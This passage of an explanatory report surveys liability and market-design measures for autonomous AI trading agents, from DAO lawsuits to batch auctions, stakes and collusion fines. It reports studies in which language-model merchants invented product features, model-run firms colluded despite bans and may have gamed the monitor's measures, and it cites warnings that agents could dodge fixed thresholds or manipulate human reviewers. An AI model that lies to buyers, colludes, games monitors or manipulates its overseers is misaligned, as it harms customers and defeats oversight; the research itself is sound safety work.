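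Allen and colleagues explain that the prosecutors' argument depended more on the work of keeping a service running than on having written the contracts. If so, someone who publishes a general toolkit for agents is at less risk of prosecution than someone who maintains a particular agent and collects its fees. This test is harder to apply to an agent that pays for its own computers and deploys its own contracts, because it is unclear who the operator is.

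### Token holders and Ooki DAO

Developers sometimes hand control of a service to a DAO, whose members vote with tokens. The founders of bZx, a service for leveraged trading, did this in 2021, and the DAO later became Ooki DAO. In September 2022, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO for offering illegal trading. The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the DAO's help chat box and online forum, and the judge accepted this as proper notice.

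In June 2023, the judge ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued like a person, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The ruling is a modest precedent because nobody appeared to defend the DAO. It also held only the DAO liable, although the CFTC had argued that token holders who voted were personally liable.

After a thief stole about $55 million from bZx in November 2021, some users sued for negligence. In March 2023, a California judge allowed the case to proceed because token holders with voting rights could plausibly be partners in a general partnership. Each partner can owe the partnership's whole debt, so someone with 0.1 per cent of the tokens might have to pay all of a $1 million judgment, then try to recover $999,000 from the other partners. In a 2024 case against Lido DAO, another judge let claims continue against three large investors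 who had allegedly taken part in running it, but dismissed the claims against a fourth.

Partnership liability gives victims somebody to sue, but it could punish small token holders who had no real influence. It would also do little for victims of an agent whose token carries no vote, since its holders look more like gamblers than partners.

### Registration, or an agent that can be sued

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that markets depend on legal identity, which societies had to invent. Athens registered its citizens, and only they could own land and enforce contracts in court. A modern company must register before it can sue or be sued. Agents have no equivalent, and Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to provide one.

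A government could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation, who would answer for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and an employer is usually bound only by an employee's acts within the authority it gave or appeared to give. If an owner tells an agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say whether the agent had authority to run a pyramid scheme. Hadfield and Koh think new liability rules may be necessary.

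Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, as it treats a corporation. Victims could then sue the agent, which would need assets of its own that a court could seize. But an agent with $50,000 that causes $2 million of damage can repay only 2.5% of it. If its owner has withdrawn the profits and is not liable for the rest, the owner can lose only the $50,000, however large the harm. Legal personhood without a large enough reserve could therefore make harmful trades more attractive.

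Hadfield and Koh also discuss keeping records of agents' past conduct and licensing agents that work in fields such as finance. They ask whether one accidental breach of contract should bar an agent permanently, and whether agents should be able to trade their records. The ERC-8004 registries already allow this and do not require an accountable human. Registration would protect people only if exchanges, hosts and other agents refused to deal with unregistered agents, because the ledger accepts any valid signature.

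### When a victim has no one to sue

The victims of the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels describe would have a good case if a known company had deployed the agent. If the deployer was anonymous, they might look for the developer, but a programmer who wrote a general toolkit and never ran the agent could fairly deny responsibility. If the contract also had no administrator and no voting tokens, the victims would have nobody to sue unless an investigator could identify the deployer from an exchange's customer records. In May 2026, Wu listed anonymous developers on decentralised infrastructure as an unresolved problem.

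People who bought fraudulent tokens through the exchange Uniswap have already been in this position. They did not know who had issued the tokens, so they sued the company that developed the exchange. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in August 2023, writing that the buyers had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025.

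Even a victim who knows who is responsible may not recover the money. The Mango Markets and Peraire-Bueno cases ended in acquittals because there was no false statement, and a sandwich bot makes no statement to its victim either. Even with a sound legal claim, a user who lost $125 to such a bot would spend more than that on a lawyer.

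## Which designs reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Lawsuits are little use against small losses, so it would be better if an exchange's rules made sandwich attacks unprofitable. Some exchanges already have such rules. Other designs make cheating more expensive or restrict what an agent can do with its wallet. Nearly all of them slow trading down, tie up money or give somebody new the power to cheat.

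### One price for everyone in the batch

A batch auction collects orders for a short time and fills them all at a single price. The pool from the first section holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollar tokens. If two buyers each pay in 100,000 tokens, one after the other, the first receives 47.62 ETH and the second 43.29. In a batch they pay in 200,000 together and receive 90.91 ETH, or 45.45 each, so nobody has a reason to pay for an earlier place.

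A sandwich bot profits by buying at one price and selling at a higher one. If its purchase and sale are in the same batch as the user's order, both happen at the same price and the bot makes no profit. The auction can also match users with each other. If somebody wants to sell 50 ETH while the market price is $2,000, the auction can match that order with the buyer's $100,000. The buyer then gets 50 ETH instead of 47.62, because neither order moves the pool's price.

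The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges in 2015, so that traders would compete on price instead of speed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later measured races between fast traders in the shares of large British companies. They estimated that eliminating those races, as batch auctions are meant to do, would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. Exchanges have been slow to adopt batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange filled orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

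On Ethereum, CoW Swap has run batch auctions since 2021. Firms called solvers compete to fill each batch, and the solver that offers users the best result wins. Solvers are new middlemen who see the orders before anyone else, and users get a good price only if several of them compete. CoW Swap makes solvers post a bond, which they can lose if they break its rules. The user also has to wait for the auction, and the market price may move in the meantime. A bot that learns of a large order early can still buy in one batch and sell in a later one, but it has to hold the tokens between batches and risk a loss.

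### Encrypted queues

Another approach is to hide orders until it is too late to trade ahead of them. The user encrypts the transaction, and a group of key holders releases the key only after a validator has fixed the transaction's place in the block. If seven of ten key holders must cooperate, a bot's owner would need seven accomplices to read orders early. But nobody can decrypt the orders if four key holders go offline.

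In 2024, Shutter, a project that builds such queues, launched one on Gnosis Chain, a smaller relative of Ethereum. Only some of the network's validators took part, so encrypted transactions had to wait until one of them added a block. Reports in 2025 put the typical wait at about three minutes, on a network that adds a block every five seconds. There seems to be no good public measurement of how much the queue has saved its users.

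Encryption may also leave clues visible, such as the sender's address or the fee. It does not stop bots that predict trades without seeing them, as some did on Base.

### Giving the profit back

A large purchase creates an opportunity for arbitrage, and an order-flow auction returns part of the arbitrage profit to the user who made the purchase. After the user in the example buys 47.62 ETH, the price is $2,205 in the pool and still $2,000 on other exchanges. A searcher can buy 47.62 ETH elsewhere for $95,238 and sell it to the pool for $100,000, a profit of $4,762. If competition raises the winning bid to the full $4,762 and the user receives 90 per cent of it, the user gets $4,286 back, which lowers the average price they paid from $2,100 to about $2,010 per ETH.

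Measured savings are smaller, because most trades barely move the price. In *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* (2024), Bachu, Wan and Moallemi studied trading apps that auction users' orders to competing firms. The auctions improved prices by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 per cent, or $40 to $50 on a $100,000 trade.

The drawback is that bidders learn something about the trade, which probably helped the bots that sandwiched private trades on Ethereum. An auction that reveals less is safer but usually attracts lower bids.

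### Pausing a falling market

Circuit breakers stop trading when a price moves too far, which gives buyers time to return. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and did so four times in March 2020. A halt can make matters worse, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it. China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016, and it stopped trading that day and again on 7 January. The authorities suspended it after four days.

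A blockchain has no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt all trading. One contract's administrator can pause one pool, but trading continues in the others. Suppose a pool pauses at $1,800 per ETH while the price elsewhere falls to $1,400. A lending contract that takes its price from the paused pool would still lend $1,440, or 80% of the paused price, against each ETH. Anyone could buy ETH for $1,400, borrow $1,440 against it and keep the $40 difference by never repaying the loan.

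In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose circuit breakers that act in stages. A sudden surge in trading would first trigger higher fees or speed limits for the fastest agents, and only a severe surge would stop all non-essential activity. They expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want the triggers to be secret and to change over time. Keeping triggers secret would be difficult on a public blockchain, where anyone can read a contract's rules. A person or company outside the contract would have to hold them, and users would have to trust that party.

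### Maker's new auctions

MakerDAO has had more success changing the auction itself. In March 2020, a lone bidder could win collateral for nothing because bids started at zero. In the auctions MakerDAO introduced in 2021, the price starts above the market price and falls until somebody buys.

Suppose the borrower's 50 ETH, worth $130 each and securing a debt of $4,333, were sold in an auction that starts at 120 per cent of the market price, or $156, and falls by 1 per cent every 90 seconds. The price would reach $130 after about half an hour. If two keepers are watching, each has a reason to buy soon after that, before the other does. A lone keeper can wait for a lower price, but the auction restarts once the price has dropped to 40 per cent of the starting level. The keeper therefore has to pay at least $62.40 per ETH, or $3,120. At that price, Maker would still lose money, but far less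 than the $4,333 it lost to a bid of zero.

The purchase also settles immediately. A keeper can borrow Dai, buy the ETH, sell it and repay the loan in a single transaction, so running out of Dai no longer stops keepers from buying.

The main drawback is the wait. In a crash, ETH may fall faster than the auction price, and then nobody buys. Maker could start the auction lower, but borrowers would get less for their collateral on ordinary days.

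### How large a stake has to be

An exchange or marketplace can also require an agent to deposit money that it loses if it cheats. Suppose cheating gains G, and somebody detects it with probability p. A cheat who is caught forfeits both the gain and a stake S. On average, cheating earns

(1 − p)G − pS

so it fails to pay when S is greater than G(1 − p)/p. With a gain of $10,000 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the stake has to exceed $40,000. If the chance is only one in a hundred, it has to exceed $990,000. Better detection can therefore save honest agents a great deal of money. If the cheat can move the gain out of reach before anyone reacts, as is often easy on a blockchain, the required stake rises to G/p, or $50,000 in the first case.

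The gain has to include what the agent could take from everyone it can cheat before losing its stake. An agent that can take $10,000 from each of 20 customers at once could gain $200,000. Stakes also exclude people who can't afford them, and somebody has to judge whether the agent cheated.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Reputation works like a stake that an agent earns instead of depositing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its ratings improve and its record grows longer. Each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take some of the money they entrusted to it and continue with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

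In a simplified version, an agent handles v dollars per period, earns a 2 per cent fee and could steal half of the money. It values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents now. If its business stays the same size, honest work is worth 0.02v / 0.05, or 0.4v. Stealing is worth 0.5v, minus the $1,000 it costs to set up again under a new name. Even if the new identity never earns anything, stealing is more profitable than honest work once v exceeds $10,000.

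An agent that handles $5,000 per period therefore earns more by staying honest, while one that handles $50,000 earns more by taking the money. Its good reputation brought it the $50,000. If a new identity costs $100 instead of $1,000, cheating becomes profitable at $1,000 per period. Gatta and colleagues prove that the temptation to cheat can rise with reputation in this way, but not that it always does. They also show that forcing a cheat to start again from nothing deters cheating more than a bad rating, which leaves part of the old record intact.

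A stake can stop cheating from being worth more than honest work, but honest agents have to pay for it. Suppose each staked dollar costs the agent one cent per period in lost interest. If the agent always loses its stake when it cheats, a stake of 12.5 per cent of the money it handles is enough, and costs about 6 per cent of its fees. If it loses the stake only one time in five, no stake is large enough for an agent that handles large sums, because each extra dollar staked reduces the value of cheating and of honest work by the same 20 cents.

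Escrow reduces the amount an agent can steal. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026, the client deposits the payment in a contract and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. The evaluator is another middleman, who could be bribed or mistaken.

### Penalties without proof

A marketplace often cannot check its sellers' claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on complaints and tested it on language-model merchants that wrote product listings from real catalogues. In an initial test, the models invented 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added, despite instructions to be honest.

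Satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so a penalty for every complaint hurts honest sellers. The researchers' rule lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate that the marketplace forgives, and c sets the overall severity. With their values of 7.5 per cent for τ and 3.6 for λ, a seller with a complaint rate of 7 per cent loses nothing. A seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for each excess complaint as one with a reputation of zero, because buyers check trusted sellers less and so miss more of their lies. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty.

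The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending them to other sellers, and by itself it barely changed how much the merchants lied. The merchants became more honest only when the researchers followed each drop in a merchant's score with a note to reconsider what might have caused it. A version of the note that stayed in the merchant's memory reduced the share of invented features by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A marketplace can impose the penalty, but the agent's owner would have to install the note. The owner might well do so, because lying reduces sales once the penalty is in place.

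In the simulation, complaints came from genuine customers. On the agent registries, where Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers as fake, a seller could buy complaints against an honest rival for a few cents. The main weakness that Gatta and colleagues identify is that sellers can restart under a new name, which the merchants in the simulation couldn't do.

### Can rules stop agents from colluding?

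Telling agents not to collude is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Institutional AI* tested a written ban and a system of fines on pairs of firms run by language models. The firms chose how much of two products to make, and could avoid competing by each specialising in a different one. Without rules, 50 per cent of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, judged by how far the firms had divided the market. With the ban in the models' instructions, 44 per cent did, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more than it had without rules.

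Fines reduced severe collusion to 5.6 per cent of runs. A simple program monitored the firms' output and issued a warning at the first sign of market division. It then fined a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. If collusion raises a firm's profit from $800 to $1,000, a 35 per cent fine is $350, so the program has to catch collusion 57 per cent of the time to make colluding unprofitable. With a 75 per cent fine, 27 per cent is enough.

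The firms kept incurring fines. The program issued 427, nearly five per run, and acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It checked for collusion using concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score the result, so the firms may have learned to satisfy the measures without competing much harder. Their total profit fell by 16 per cent, but part of that drop came from the fines, so it is unclear how much buyers would have gained.

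*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the pricing market that Fish and colleagues had studied, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as both sellers. The table shows results for the instructions that had led to the highest prices. Its index is calculated like the earlier profit-gain index, but from prices instead of profits.

| Intervention | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
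| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| A warning that somebody is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Damages deducted from profits | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The damages grew with the size and length of the overcharge. The agents received only their reduced profits as feedback, not the formula, and this was enough to bring the price close to the competitive level. A real authority would struggle to copy this, because calculating the overcharge requires knowing what the competitive price would have been. Adding a third seller lowered prices most, but an extra competitor normally lowers prices even without collusion. The index allows for this by using a lower competitive price of about $1.38.

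The warning worked better here than the ban did in *Institutional AI*. The difference may not mean much, because the two experiments used different models and wording, and Garra ran each condition only seven times. In both experiments, taking money from the agents worked better than the warning or ban alone.

Owners could also train their agents to show restraint, as Agent Bazaar did, but an owner who profits from high prices has no reason to.

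### Limits on the wallet

Spending limits are among the cheapest measures. An owner can keep the money in a smart contract and give the agent a key that works only for listed contracts, up to a daily amount and until a set date. If the limit is $500 a day and the owner checks every morning, a mistake or a theft should cost at most about $500.

Such limits protect the owner much better than they protect anyone else, because they restrict what leaves the wallet, and an agent can do a lot of damage with little money. The bot that set off four liquidations sold only 6 ETH, but the borrowers lost 400 ETH. An attacker who drains a faulty contract may need almost no money of its own, because it can borrow the funds and repay the loan in the same transaction.

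A list of permitted actions protects other people better. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and that the market's software block anything outside it. An analyst could then buy data but not trade. This makes the agent less flexible, because it also has to pass up honest opportunities that its owner did not foresee.

Owners can require human approval for important actions, but this does not scale well. Bitquery found one x402 wallet making three payments a second. If each payment took ten seconds to approve, an owner would need 30 people working at all times. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

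### A separate economy for agents

Governments or companies could separate the markets where agents trade from everyone else's, instead of restricting agents one by one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, an earlier paper by much of the same Google DeepMind group, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how easily trouble in an agent market could spread to the human economy. They expect a large, poorly insulated agent economy to emerge by accident. They suggest, among other measures, giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money, so that a flash crash among agents does less damage to the human economy.

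Complete insulation would make the market useless, because agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the leakage problem, and proposes a market with a few monitored connections. Insulation also requires every exchange to cooperate. If nine exchanges refuse to convert the agents' currency and a tenth accepts it, money can flow through the tenth. Terra is a discouraging precedent, because it also had its own currencies and savers freely bought them.

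Tomašev and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also propose taxes on externalities. The agent in the second section sold reports that cost $2 to make and did $3 of damage to outsiders. A tax of $3 would raise its cost to $5, and it would stop selling to buyers who value a report at $3 or $4. The paper's example is a shared database, where an agent would pay more to add material that mostly repeats what is already there. To set such a tax, somebody has to measure the harm, which is difficult even for a database because repetition is sometimes useful.

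A small tax on every transaction avoids this problem. The paper suggests one to discourage agents from flooding a market with requests, but notes that it has drawbacks. A small tax would be a poor defence against sandwich attacks. The bot in the earlier example traded $209,502 to make $9,502, so only a tax above 4.5 per cent would have made the attack unprofitable. For the smaller RATO attack, the tax would have to exceed 1.7 per cent, and at that rate an honest user would pay $1,700 to trade $100,000. A tax can also drive traders to other markets. After Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, more than half of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London, and Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

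The paper's other proposal is to reward agents for more than profit, such as following safety rules or producing results that last. Safety checks take time and computing power, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that don't. A trusted certificate could let the safer agents charge more. But a certificate is another proxy objective, and agents would gain by passing its tests with as little effort as possible. It would help only if the tests covered the most important harms and somebody kept updating them.

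### Who would enforce these measures?

| Measure | Who would set and enforce it | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | An exchange | On CoW Swap and some stock exchanges |
| Encrypted queues | Validators and key holders | On a small scale |
| Returning profit to users | Wallets and private channels | Yes, on Ethereum |
| Trading halts | Stock exchanges and regulators, or a contract's administrator | Widely for shares, one contract at a time on blockchains |
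| Falling-price liquidation auctions | A lending service | Yes, by Maker |
| Stakes | A network or marketplace | For validators and solvers, but rarely for trading agents |
| Complaint penalties and collusion fines for agents | A marketplace or competition authority | In simulations |
| Spending limits | The agent's owner | Yes, but many developers leave them out |
| Insulated agent markets and taxes on harm | Governments, probably acting together | Only as proposals for agents |

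Most measures in use benefit whoever adopts them. An exchange that prevents sandwich attacks can attract users, and an owner who sets a spending limit protects their own money. Most measures that mainly protect strangers still exist only in simulations and papers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals still need practical development.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments license private auditors and insurers to do part of the enforcement. An insurer would charge more to cover a dangerous agent, so the agent's owner would save money by making it safer. This works only if the owner would otherwise have to pay for the damage, so the proposal also depends on registering every agent to a legal owner, which they also consider.

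An organisation would have to run that register and decide which agents to exclude. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture such an organisation and turn its controls against others. Splitting the job among several organisations would make capture harder, but it would slow down any decision to stop an agent, and a crash like the one in 2010 is over in minutes.
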